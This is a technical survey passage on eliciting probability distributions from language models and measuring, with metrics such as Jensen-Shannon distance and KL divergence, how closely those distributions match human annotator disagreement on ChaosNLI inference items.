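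Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, tested how much these choices matter for pragmatic interpretation. They used an existing set of questions on seven topics: coherence, humour, deceit, irony, indirect speech, metaphor and Grice's maxims, which are his principles of cooperative conversation. Each topic had 20 to 40 items with two, four or five possible answers, one of which was the intended non-literal interpretation. They ran four models, the largest being two versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and determined each model's answers in five ways:

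- The model wrote an answer freely, and the researchers classified it by hand.
- They scored the full text of each option.
- They scored the option's letter or number.
- The model rated each option on a five-point scale, and they averaged the ratings by their probabilities.
- They compared numerical representations of the prompt and the option, known as embeddings, and chose the most similar option.

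The best method depended on the model. Scoring the labels worked best for three of the four models. For the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free answers were slightly more accurate, and scoring the full text also beat scoring the labels. The best method also depended on the topic. For text-davinci-002, another OpenAI model, free answers, full-text scores and label scores each worked best on some topics. Ratings did not justify the extra effort, even though Tsvilodub and colleagues reported only the best of four rating scales for each model.

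Researchers who try several methods and report the most favourable one can make a model look more human without changing the model itself. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest committing to an analysis in advance.

Their comparison with people was coarser than ChaosNLI allows. For each topic, they calculated how often a model picked the intended interpretation and checked how well that rate predicted people's choices. A model could match people's overall rate on irony while failing on different items than people do. They left the full distribution over answers to later work. Their results therefore show that the method affects which answer a model appears to choose, but not how much it affects the match with people's answers on items where people disagree.

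### Sampling answers repeatedly

Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. This works with any model and any kind of answer. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) chose a sample size of 100 to match the number of annotators in ChaosNLI.

If the model answers immediately and the temperature is 1, the counts approach the token probabilities as the sample grows, with as much random error as a human panel of the same size would have. For the scores of 20, 18 and 15, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of entailment answers from 88% to 98%. At 0.2, the model would give another answer less than once in 10,000 times.

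Sampling becomes a different method when the model writes out its reasoning first. The probability of an answer a is then a sum over all the pieces of reasoning r that the model might write:

P(a) = Σ_r P(r) × P(a | r)

Suppose that a model's reasoning concludes that a statement is entailed 70% of the time and that it is neutral 30% of the time. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the answer letter that follows is almost certain, because the reasoning already contains the conclusion. A researcher who reads the letter probabilities after a single sample of reasoning will therefore see about 99% for one answer. To recover the 70 to 30 split, the researcher would have to sample the reasoning many times, which takes a lot of computation because each answer may require hundreds or thousands of tokens.

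Developers of many commercial reasoning models do not expose token probabilities, so researchers cannot use them to measure how often a model would give each answer. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, name OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Bedrock as services where this method is unavailable. But access varies between models and settings, and *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) obtained token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Services that return token probabilities often include only the few most likely tokens, so an unlikely answer may be missing.

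### Asking for percentages

The remaining method is to ask the model for the distribution. A researcher might tell the model that 100 people judged the parachute statement and ask how many chose each label. The figures in the model's reply, such as "entailment 55%, neutral 42%, contradiction 3%", are the verbalised distribution. The method needs only the model's text, and a single reply covers all the answers. The prompt must make clear that the question is about people's choices, not the model's confidence in each label.

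The percentages a model states may not add up to 100. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) found this problem in some models. Researchers can rescale the figures, so that 60, 30 and 20 become about 55, 27 and 18, but this hides the model's mistake.

Models also tend to give round numbers. Merdjanovska and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. It used only eight values across the dataset, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. These ratings measured confidence in a single label, but if the same pattern affects estimates of the share of people who choose each answer, a model's estimates could hardly distinguish a 70% majority from a 73% one.

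Combining written figures with token probabilities reduced the problem. Suppose the model writes "95", but the first digit had a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8, and the second had a 70% chance of being 5 and a 30% chance of being 0. The expected values of the digits are 8.6 and 3.5, so the estimate becomes 86 + 3.5 = 89.5. This method produced at least 630 different values on each of four datasets. However, it treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true, and it requires token probabilities, which many services withhold.

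Some models cannot state a distribution well when asked for one. Chen and colleagues first tried asking Mixtral and Llama 3 directly for distributions over NLI labels, found this difficult, and went back to reading the letter scores. For questions without fixed options, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a variant called Verbalized Sampling, in which a model writes several possible responses at once and gives each a probability.

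### What each method estimates

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that a good model should give different distributions under different methods, because the methods have different targets. A probability can describe how a text is likely to continue, which response is best, or how often something happens in the world.

Their biased coin illustrates the difference. Suppose that it lands heads 70% of the time.

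- The probability that a text about a coin toss continues with "heads" depends on what people write. Wagner and Abend cite work in which models favoured heads even when told that the coin was fair, because heads is the more common word in such texts. The figure could be 80% or 90%.
- If someone asks for a prediction of the next toss, the best response is always "heads", so the probability of that response should be 100%.
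- If someone asks how often the coin lands heads, the correct figure is 70%, and a model can report it by writing "70%".

A model could do all three tasks perfectly and give a different number for each. The 100% in the second case does not mean the model treats heads as certain, so it should not match the coin's probability of heads.

The wording of a prompt can change which distribution a model's probabilities should match. Wagner and Abend discuss an example from earlier research in which a model either continues the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" or answers a question about which word is most likely to come next. When the model continues the phrase, its probabilities for "is" and "are" should reflect how often writers use each. When it answers the question, its probability for "are" should be close to 1 if "are" is the more frequent word. Researchers had treated a difference between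 the two sets of probabilities as a flaw in the model, but Wagner and Abend would expect it.

The share of annotators who choose a label is a frequency, like the coin's 70%, so by this argument asking for a verbalised distribution is the natural way to get it. When an instruction-tuned model is asked whether a statement is entailed, its letter probabilities belong to the second target. The prompt asks for the best label, so putting 99% on the majority label is a good answer.

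The argument is about ideal models, and real ones only approximate any of the three targets. The argument also depends on the request. When a researcher asks a model to answer as one randomly chosen member of the public would, always giving the most popular answer is no longer the best response, because the answers should vary as people's do.

### Testing the methods against each other

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, ran the coin example as an experiment. They told models how biased a coin was and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities of H and T were far from the stated bias. When the models instead wrote a sequence of 30 flips, or stated the distribution directly, the results were much closer to that bias.

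Wagner and Abend criticize this study for assuming that a model's output distribution should match human variation, and for confusing the probability of a response with the probability that something is true. The criticism is only partly fair for the coin flip. A person simulating a flip should say "tails" some of the time, so a model that nearly always says "heads" has not followed the instruction. Their account does offer a plausible explanation, which is that training rewards models for giving the single best answer, and they still respond this way when asked for a random one.

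Meister and colleagues then compared the methods on real opinions. They asked five models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats, or people in a particular country, had answered survey questions, and how likely American readers were to read certain books. In half the conditions, the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions. For the three models they tested with every method, the table shows the average share of probability that was misplaced, where 0 is a perfect match.

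| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised distribution | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled with a temperature | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |

Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.363. GPT-4 was the worst of the three models when scored on its token probabilities, much worse than this uniform baseline, but the best when scored on the percentages it wrote out. Those percentages were also closer to the groups' actual opinions than people's guesses were, scoring 0.204 against 0.250 on the questions that both answered.

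Rescaling with a temperature halved GPT-4's error, so much of that error came from probabilities that were too concentrated. Rescaling hardly helped Llama 3, so its token probabilities must also have favoured the wrong answers, or favoured the right ones by the wrong amount. The sequences of 30 answers did worse than the written percentages, but sampling error accounts for some of the difference, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have scored 0.115.

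The advantage of written percentages could be smaller on pragmatic items than on survey questions. People publish and discuss survey results, so a model's training data may include information about the groups it is asked to describe. Nobody publishes polls on what a sentence implies, such as whether a parachutist is falling to safety. The difficulties that Chen and colleagues had with Mixtral and Llama 3 also suggest that the advantage is smaller on pragmatic items.

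Researchers have nevertheless adopted the method widely. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used it in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* for models up to GPT-5, citing the results of Meister and colleagues and the lack of access to token probabilities. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *CogGym*, a collection of 258 psychology experiments that includes pragmatic language use, because answers hardly varied when they ran each of 50 models ten times on every question. They still used the repeated answers to compare averages, but asked for written percentages to compare whole distributions.

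Recent direct comparisons confirm that the methods can give very different results. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B where passengers departing from one American airport would fly. When the model named one destination at a time, nearly all its answers were the same, and raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 barely increased the variety. When it wrote out a distribution, it spread the probability over many airports. That spread is more plausible for a real airport, but the percentages may still be wrong.

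The methods have agreed better on questions with a correct answer. *Empirical Characterization* compared written and token probabilities for Llama 3.3 70B on 191 difficult science questions and found similar trends, though the token probabilities were noisier. GPT-5.2 also showed similar trends on 30 of these questions, although the fitted model's main coefficient was about 1.06 with written probabilities and 0.80 with token probabilities.

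How well repeated sampling works also depends on how developers trained the model. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built distributions from models' predictions of how individual people would act in economic games and answer personality questionnaires. General-purpose models predicted the average person better but underestimated how much people vary. Models further trained on records of human behaviour preserved more of this variation, though they were often worse at predicting individuals.

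## Measuring the distance and reading the estimated human bound

Researchers measure the distance between the human and model distributions for the same item. They use several measures, which can rank the same two models differently. To interpret the distance, they need reference points, usually the uniform baseline and the estimated human bound, which is the distance between the judgement distributions of two separate groups of people.

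### Distances between unordered labels

The simplest measure is total variation. It adds up the differences between the two distributions, ignoring their signs, and halves the sum:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i is the share of people who chose answer i, and q_i is the model's probability for it. Total variation is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to other answers to match people's choices, from 0 to 1. On the parachute item, people split 50/50/0 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. A model that gives 97/2/1 is off by 47, 48 and 1 percentage points, and half the sum of these gives a total variation of 0.48. A model that gives each label a third has a total variation of 0.33.

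Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For the 97/2/1 model, with natural logarithms, the calculation is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.97) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.02) = −0.33 + 1.61 = 1.28

Contradiction adds nothing to the KL divergence because no annotator chose it. The largest term is for neutral, which half of the annotators chose but the model gave only 2%. A uniform guess has a KL divergence of ln(0.5/0.333), or 0.41. Multiplying KL by the number of annotators measures how badly a distribution explains their answers. The 100 labels on this item are about e^128 times as probable under a 50/50 split as under the model's distribution. They are about e^41 times as probable under the 50/50 split as under a uniform guess.

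KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the model's distribution comes first, KL is infinite for both the 97/2/1 model and the uniform guess, because each gives some probability to contradiction, which no annotator chose. Nie and colleagues put the human distribution first.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = ½(p + q):

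JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

For the 97/2/1 model, the average of the human and model distributions is 73.5/26/0.5. The KL divergence from this average is 0.134 for the human distribution and 0.225 for the model distribution. The mean of these two values, 0.180, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root, 0.42, is the Jensen-Shannon distance. With natural logarithms, the divergence is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, and the distance is at most 0.83. Unlike the divergence, the distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Nie and colleagues used the distance as their main measure for ChaosNLI.

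| Measure on the parachute item | Model, 60/35/5 | Uniform guess | Model, 97/2/1 | One person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.28 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) relates these values to the number of answers needed to tell a model from people. Suppose someone receives a batch of answers that came either all from people or all from the model, and has to work out which. The paper proves that ln(1/ε) divided by the divergence (in natural logarithms) is enough answers to keep the chance of a mistake below ε. For a 5% chance of a mistake, 17 answers are enough to tell the 97/2/1 model from the annotators. At a distance of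 0.06, the formula gives more than 800. Fewer answers may be enough in both cases, because the formula gives a sufficient number, which may not be the minimum.

### Why a confident answer loses to a guess

The 97/2/1 model's answer is defensible, but the model scores worse than the uniform guess on every measure in the table because its probabilities are far off for two labels. The guess is only moderately off for each label, although it does not depend on the text and gives a third of its probability to an answer that nobody chose.

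How large a majority the confident model needs to beat the uniform guess depends on the measure. If people split between two of the three labels and the model puts its 97% on the more popular one, it beats the uniform guess on Jensen-Shannon distance once about 59% of people choose that label. The threshold is about 65% for total variation and 72% for KL. On an item with a 65 to 35 split, the model therefore does better than the uniform guess on Jensen-Shannon distance but worse on KL. On the disputed SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI, a model can do worse than the uniform baseline and still pick the majority label far more often than random guessing would.

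The uniform baseline's score depends on how much people disagree about the items. Its average Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.321 on abductive NLI, 0.383 on SNLI and 0.302 on MNLI, where people's answers are the most spread out. A model with a distance of 0.31 would do much better than the baseline on SNLI but slightly worse on MNLI.

A guesser could beat the uniform baseline without reading any item, just by using how common each label is overall. In ChaosNLI's SNLI items, about 30% of all labels are entailment, 50% neutral and 20% contradiction. Predicting those shares for every item would lower the average KL divergence from 0.55 to about 0.48. On MNLI, the same strategy would lower it from 0.36 to about 0.32. A model that only just beats the uniform baseline may therefore have learned little more than which labels are common.

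### Distances on a scale

Total variation, KL and Jensen-Shannon treat answers as unordered categories. Researchers usually treat the three NLI labels this way, but it does not suit ratings. If everyone rates a statement's likelihood at 50 out of 100, a model that always outputs 60 is closer than one that always outputs 95, but total variation is 1 for both because neither ever outputs 50. Grouping the ratings into bins helps only partly, because the result then depends on the bin boundaries.

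Wasserstein distance accounts for the order. It is the smallest average distance that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 10 for the first model and 45 for the second. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, used it for ratings from 0 to 100 of how likely one event is to follow another, such as worse traffic after an accident on the highway. They preferred it to KL because people and models may use different parts of the scale.

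Wasserstein distance has a weakness on items that split people into two camps. If half the people answer 20 and half answer 80, a model that always answers 20 has a distance of 30. So does a model that always answers 50, although nobody gave that answer. Researchers can distinguish the two models by plotting the ratings.

### Finding the items that divide people

All these distances compare distributions one item at a time, but a researcher who wants to send controversial items to human reviewers needs to know whether the model is less certain on items where people disagree more. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the correlation of variances. It calculates the variance for people and for the model on each item, then correlates the two across items. For a yes-or-no question to which a share p of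 people answer yes, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split and zero when everyone agrees.

The correlation can be high even if the distributions are far apart. Shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance, so a model could give the opposite answer to the majority on every item and still have a perfect correlation. The distance can also be small when the model is wrong about which items divide people more. In an example from Ni and colleagues, 33% of people say yes to one item and 40% to another. A model that predicts 40% and 33% is off by 7 points on each item but gets the order wrong. A model that predicts 15% and 40% gets the order right but is off by 9 points on average. Ni and colleagues therefore report both measures.

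For questions with more than two answers, researchers can correlate entropies instead. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, shows that this requires more annotators than measuring the distance does. When Kohli drew small samples from ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item, the entropy of three labels correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for 10 labels and 0.85 for 20. With three labels per item, even a model whose probabilities exactly matched the spread of human judgements would therefore appear to rank the items poorly by how much people disagree.

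### The estimated human bound in ChaosNLI

To estimate how closely people could match the human distributions, Nie and colleagues drew 200 random items from each of ChaosNLI's three sets and collected another 100 labels per item from people who had not contributed to the main data. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between the original and new label distributions was 0.0421 on abductive NLI, 0.0614 on SNLI and 0.0695 on MNLI. They list these figures in their results table as estimated human performance, and note that they can also be viewed as the distance between two separate sets of 100 opinions.

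The second group's most popular label matched the first group's on 97% of the abductive items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. Some mismatches are unavoidable on closely divided items, where a few people can change which label is most popular.

Nie and colleagues did not calculate how much of the distance between the groups comes from chance, but standard statistics can approximate it. *Generalization of Entropy Based Divergence Measures for Symbolic Sequence Analysis* (Ré and Azad, 2014) explains that Jensen-Shannon divergence can be interpreted as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that two groups of n people label an item with K possible answers. We can model their 2n labels with one distribution for everyone or a separate distribution for each group. Separate distributions always fit at least as well, and they raise the log-likelihood by 2n times the divergence between the groups.

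If both groups are random samples from the same population, twice that gain approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of the sum of K − 1 squared standard normal variables. It follows that

JS ≈ χ²(K−1) / 4n

The distance is the square root of this. On average, the square root of a chi-square variable is about 0.80 with one degree of freedom and 1.25 with two. With 100 people per group, dividing these figures by 2√100, or 20, gives an expected distance of about 0.040 for two answers and 0.063 for three, even when the two groups have no real difference of opinion.

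Work in other fields supports the approximation. *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002) derives the behaviour of the divergence in random sequences, with applications to DNA. *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (Zunino, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations of pairs of signals from the same source, in which the distance shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula predicts.

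Even if a model's probabilities equalled the true share of people who would choose each label, they would not exactly match a sample of 100. However, only the human sample would contain sampling error, so the expected divergence would be half that between two such samples, and the distance would be smaller by a factor of √2. The resulting distance is about 0.028 for two answers and 0.044 for three.

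| Average Jensen-Shannon distance | Abductive NLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Reported distance between two groups of 100 | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |
| Expected from sampling alone | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Expected for a model that knows the true shares | 0.028 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

Sampling error alone would produce distances close to those Nie and colleagues reported. The MNLI figure is about 10% higher than expected. Chance variation in an average over 200 items is only about 0.002, so there may be a small real difference between the two groups on MNLI. The formula is less accurate for rare labels. If almost nobody in the population would choose contradiction, an item effectively has two answers and its expected distance falls towards 0.040. If one to three people in 100 would choose it, the distance can be slightly larger than the formula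 gives.

The approximation is much less accurate for KL. It predicts average divergences of about 0.01 for two answers and 0.02 for three, while the reported figures are between 0.037 and 0.041. KL is very sensitive to labels that a few people in one group chose but nobody in the other group did, which probably explains most of the difference.

### What the bound does not measure

A model can pass the human bound without understanding the sentences better than people do. A model with good estimates of the true shares would pass it simply because its distribution contains no sampling error. This advantage disappears if researchers estimate the model's distribution from 100 sampled answers, which raises its expected distance to 0.040 or 0.063, the same as for a second group of people.

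The bound also doesn't measure how well one person would do. A single annotator's label on the parachute item is 0.46 from the crowd, farther than the uniform guess. A person could instead estimate how 100 others would split, but Nie and colleagues did not ask anyone to do this.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, offer a way to express a model's error as a number of people. They use squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the two distributions. For m randomly chosen people, its expected value is

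(1 − Σ p_i²) / m

On the parachute item, the labels of m randomly chosen people have an average squared error of 0.5/m. The 97/2/1 model has a squared error of 0.45, about the same as one person's label. The uniform guess has a squared error of 0.167, the same as three people's labels on average. Li and colleagues applied the method to the pooled votes of 32 models on ChaosNLI and found that they matched the crowd about as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 people would, depending on the dataset. These figures also need a baseline, since a uniform guess can do as well as three people on an evenly divided item.

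The number of annotators has a large effect on the bound. The table shows the expected Jensen-Shannon distances for groups of different sizes.

| People per group | Two groups, two answers | Two groups, three answers | True shares known, two answers | True shares known, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.044 |

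The figures for groups of 10 are rough, since many labels would have an expected count of only one or two. They still show that a small panel can make a model seem much closer to human performance, even when neither its answers nor the population has changed. Suppose a model's distance from the true shares is 0.22 on items with three labels. With 100 annotators, its measured distance would be about 0.23, more than three times the distance between two groups of people. With 10 annotators, it would be about 0.27, compared with 0.20 between the groups.

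The same applies to Wasserstein distance. Kamath and colleagues had 30 new people rate 30 of their items, and the new average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the old ones, but individual ratings still vary. If an item's ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the Wasserstein distance between two groups of 30 people from the same population will average between 6 and 7 points. Kamath and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per item from each model, so comparing people with models is about as noisy as comparing people with each other.

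### Mistakes in reading published scores

Researchers use the abbreviation JSD for both the distance and the divergence. Nie and colleagues define it as the distance, which is the square root of the divergence. *Capturing Label Distribution* (2021) and Madaan and colleagues cite them for the measure but call it a divergence. A distance of 0.22 corresponds to a divergence of 0.048. Comparing that divergence with the SNLI bound, which is a distance of 0.0614, would wrongly suggest that the model matched the crowd better than other people do. The model's distance is more than three times the bound.

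Readers also cannot convert between average divergence and average distance. For example, if two items have divergences of 0 and 0.16, their average distance is 0.20, but the square root of their average divergence is 0.28.

The base of the logarithm also changes the scores. With base 2, the divergence and the distance both have a maximum of 1. The distance rises from 0.42 to 0.51 for the 97/2/1 model on the parachute item, and from 0.36 to 0.44 for the uniform guess. A single paper can use two bases. On ChaosNLI's SNLI items, the uniform baseline has a KL divergence of 0.5457. In natural logarithms, that equals ln 3 minus the average entropy, so the average entropy is 0.553. Nie and colleagues report the entropy as 0.80, which is the same value in base 2.

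KL divergence is infinite when a model gives zero probability to a label that some people chose, which can happen when researchers sample the model's answers or ask it for percentages. They then have to replace the zero with a small number, and the result depends on which number they use. Suppose that 30% of people choose contradiction and the model never does in 100 samples. Contradiction contributes about 1.35 to the divergence if researchers add a third of an answer to each label's count, but about 6.5 if they replace the zero with one in ten billion. Probabilities close to zero can also dominate an average. On abductive NLI, the smaller version of BERT had almost exactly the same Jensen-Shannon distance as the uniform baseline, but its KL divergence was 3.80, compared with 0.41 for the baseline.

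An average over all items can hide poor results on the ones that divide people. Kohli trained the same classifier in several ways and calculated its KL divergence separately for the ChaosNLI items with low, medium and high disagreement. After ordinary training on majority labels, the divergences were 0.158, 0.222 and 0.299. Another version, trained with half of the probability in every label spread evenly over the three answers, had divergences of 0.265, 0.196 and 0.143. The overall averages were fairly similar, at 0.226 and 0.201, even though the first classifier did best on the low-disagreement items and the second on the high-disagreement ones. The second was no better at recognizing which items divide people, since the correlation between its entropy and people's was 0.446, compared with 0.487 for the first.

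A distance score is hard to interpret without reference points. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation of 0.57 between GPT-5's labels and people's. By comparison, two halves of the human annotators were 0.45 apart on average, and a randomized baseline was 0.75 away from people. GPT-5 had therefore covered 60% of the distance from random labels to human agreement. When the study used broader categories, the distance between the human halves fell to 0.19, and GPT-5's distance from people fell to 0.33. Much of the original 0.57 thus came from how finely the labels divided the material.

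## How closely models match people on textual inference

Since 2020, researchers have used ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements per item, as the main test of whether models reproduce human disagreement about textual inference. The lowest comparable Jensen-Shannon distance between models and people has fallen from 0.21 to 0.16 on abductive items, but on SNLI a classifier from 2020 still has the lowest. All the comparable distances are more than three times the distance between two groups of people.

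### The classifiers of 2020

Nie and colleagues tested nine classifiers built on BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa, BART, ALBERT and DistilBERT. They trained each classifier on either more than 900,000 pairs from SNLI and MNLI or about 170,000 abductive items, with one label per item. These classifiers are very small by current standards, and their scores are now useful mainly as a starting point.

The large version of RoBERTa came closest to human judgements on the abductive items, with a distance of 0.213, and BART came closest on SNLI, with 0.220. Both distances are well below the uniform baseline. On MNLI, where that baseline is hardest to beat, all nine classifiers did slightly worse than uniform guessing, with distances of 0.306 to 0.317 against the baseline's 0.302. The classifiers also picked the majority label only 51% to 64% of the time, and their KL divergences were at least about twice the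 baseline's, which suggests they were often confident in answers that few people chose.

The MNLI results illustrate the lack of correlation that Nie and colleagues reported between accuracy and closeness to human judgements. RoBERTa-large was the most accurate classifier there, at 64%, but BERT-base, at 56%, was slightly closer to people's judgements. On the abductive items, however, ranking the nine classifiers by accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by closeness. People often agree almost unanimously on those items, so a confident model gets much closer to their judgements by choosing the right answer.

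Size had a similarly mixed effect. The large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were more accurate than the base versions on all three sets. Their probabilities were also closer to the spread of human judgements on the abductive items and SNLI, but farther from it on MNLI. For RoBERTa, the distance fell from 0.239 to 0.213 on the abductive items and rose from 0.307 to 0.311 on MNLI.

The classifiers may have learned the labelling patterns in the original datasets more than the views of a typical reader. RoBERTa-large matched MNLI's official labels 67% of the time, about as often as the majority of a second group of 100 people did (66%). But it matched the new majority labels only 64% of the time, while the second group's majority matched them 86% of the time.

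Nie and colleagues also divided the items into groups of about equal size by how much people disagreed. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 in the group with the most agreement to about 0.5 in the group with the least, where most models scored below 60%. Some of this drop is unavoidable when people are closely divided. The models' distance from the human distribution also grew with disagreement. DistilBERT was an exception on the abductive items, probably because it gave both answers similar probabilities on most of them.

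### Instruction-following models in 2023

Lee and colleagues tested models that answer a written prompt. Google trained its Flan-T5 models on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, including SNLI and MNLI. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, had an unknown amount of NLI training, and the chatbot Stable Vicuna had none. The largest Flan-T5 model, Flan-T5-XXL, has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 355 million for RoBERTa-large.

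Lee and colleagues first tested several ways of getting a distribution from each model, using 100 random items from each set, then chose one way for each model. They sampled answers repeatedly from Flan-T5 and used token probabilities for the other two models. The choice mattered most for Stable Vicuna, whose average distance in the trial was 0.33 with token probabilities and 0.50 with sampling.

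Flan-T5-XXL scored 0.159 on the abductive items, 0.270 on SNLI and 0.271 on MNLI. It beat uniform guessing on MNLI, which none of the 2020 classifiers had done, but did worse than all of them on SNLI. Lee and colleagues write that none of their models came closer than RoBERTa-large on the abductive items, but Flan-T5-XXL's 0.159 is well below the 0.213 that Nie and colleagues reported for RoBERTa-large.

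OpenAI's much larger model did worse, at 0.254, 0.348 and 0.373. On most items it put nearly all its probability on one answer (entropy below 0.1), while the entropy of people's answers on SNLI and MNLI was mostly between 0.8 and 1.0. Increasing Flan-T5 from 780 million to 3 billion parameters reduced the distance on all three sets. Increasing it from 3 to 11 billion changed the distance little on the abductive items and MNLI, and raised it on SNLI from 0.255 to 0.270.

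Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help. With five examples, text-davinci-003's distance from human judgements fell from 0.254 to 0.233 on the abductive items, but rose from 0.348 to 0.396 on SNLI and from 0.376 to 0.425 on MNLI. Flan-T5-XXL barely changed on the abductive items and got slightly worse on the other two sets. Each example shows a single correct answer, so the examples demonstrate the task but not people's disagreement about the answers.

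On the 100 items that divided people most, Stable Vicuna came closest to the human judgements (a distance of 0.189), and text-davinci-003 was furthest away (0.435). But Stable Vicuna was uncertain about nearly everything, and its accuracy on the whole of SNLI was 34%, about the same as random guessing. Lee and colleagues dismissed its good score as a coincidence. They also looked at 318 items for which Jiang and de Marneffe had identified a reason for human disagreement, and saw no relationship between how uncertain the models were and how much people disagreed for any of the reasons.

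### Base models and the effect of scale

Madaan and colleagues tested six base models, three from Mistral and three from Meta's Llama 3.1 family (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters). They put a few solved examples in the prompt and read the probabilities of the answer letters. They report that on all three parts of ChaosNLI, the models came closer to the human distributions than uniform guessing or BERT did, and larger models came closer than smaller ones, but all of them stayed far from the human bound.

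They also trained two Llama-style models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and found that the distance decreased steadily during training. The smaller model's accuracy on SNLI and MNLI never rose above chance, so a shrinking distance does not necessarily mean that a model is getting better at the task. The model could also be learning how common each label is, or spreading probability more evenly.

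Madaan and colleagues plotted these results without listing the values, and they call their measure a "divergence", so it is unclear whether they took the square root. If their chart combines their own divergences with the older distances, it exaggerates the models' advantage over BERT and uniform guessing and understates how far the models are from people. The effect of scale would be unaffected, because it comes from comparing their own models with each other.

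Larger models may also get better results because they have memorized test items. Madaan and colleagues looked for overlap between the test items and the training data of the two models they had trained themselves, and found that it had almost no effect on accuracy. They could not check the released Llama and Mistral models this way.

Larger models also tended to do better on a broader test, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which combines ChaosNLI with 19 other datasets of human answers, including surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A model scores 0 if it does no better than uniform guessing and 100 if it matches the human answers perfectly. In the model families tested at several sizes, scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 scored −12 with 3 billion parameters, 24 with 32 billion and 28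 with 72 billion. The best of the 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41. These are overall scores, so results on ChaosNLI alone could follow a different pattern.

### Why the newer base models did better

Scale partly explains why Madaan and colleagues' results differ from the 2020 results. Even their smallest model has more than 20 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large. The large versions of the 2020 models were only about three times the size of the base versions, so an effect of scale would have been hard to detect.

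The newer models also had no further training on single NLI labels, and a comparison of accuracies suggests that this matters. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, Llama 3.1 405B matched the official labels less often than RoBERTa-large did (64% against 67%) but matched the new majority labels more often (70% against 64%). Training on hundreds of thousands of official labels strongly favours learning how those datasets were labelled. A base model has learned mostly from ordinary writing, plus the few examples in its prompt.

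On SNLI, Llama 3.1 405B chose the majority label 67% of the time, compared with 79% for RoBERTa-large. Llama could still match the human distributions more closely than RoBERTa-large by being less confident when its top answer is wrong.

The source of the probabilities also changed, from a classifier's label outputs to the probabilities of the letters A, B and C. Madaan and colleagues' prompt template always listed entailment first, neutral second and contradiction third, so a bias towards one letter would have favoured the same label every time.

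These studies cannot show how much each difference contributed, because all the differences occurred together. A researcher could separate them by training one of the Llama models on single labels and measuring its distance from the human judgements before and after, with the same prompt and the same way of reading the answers.

### Answers that count as wrong

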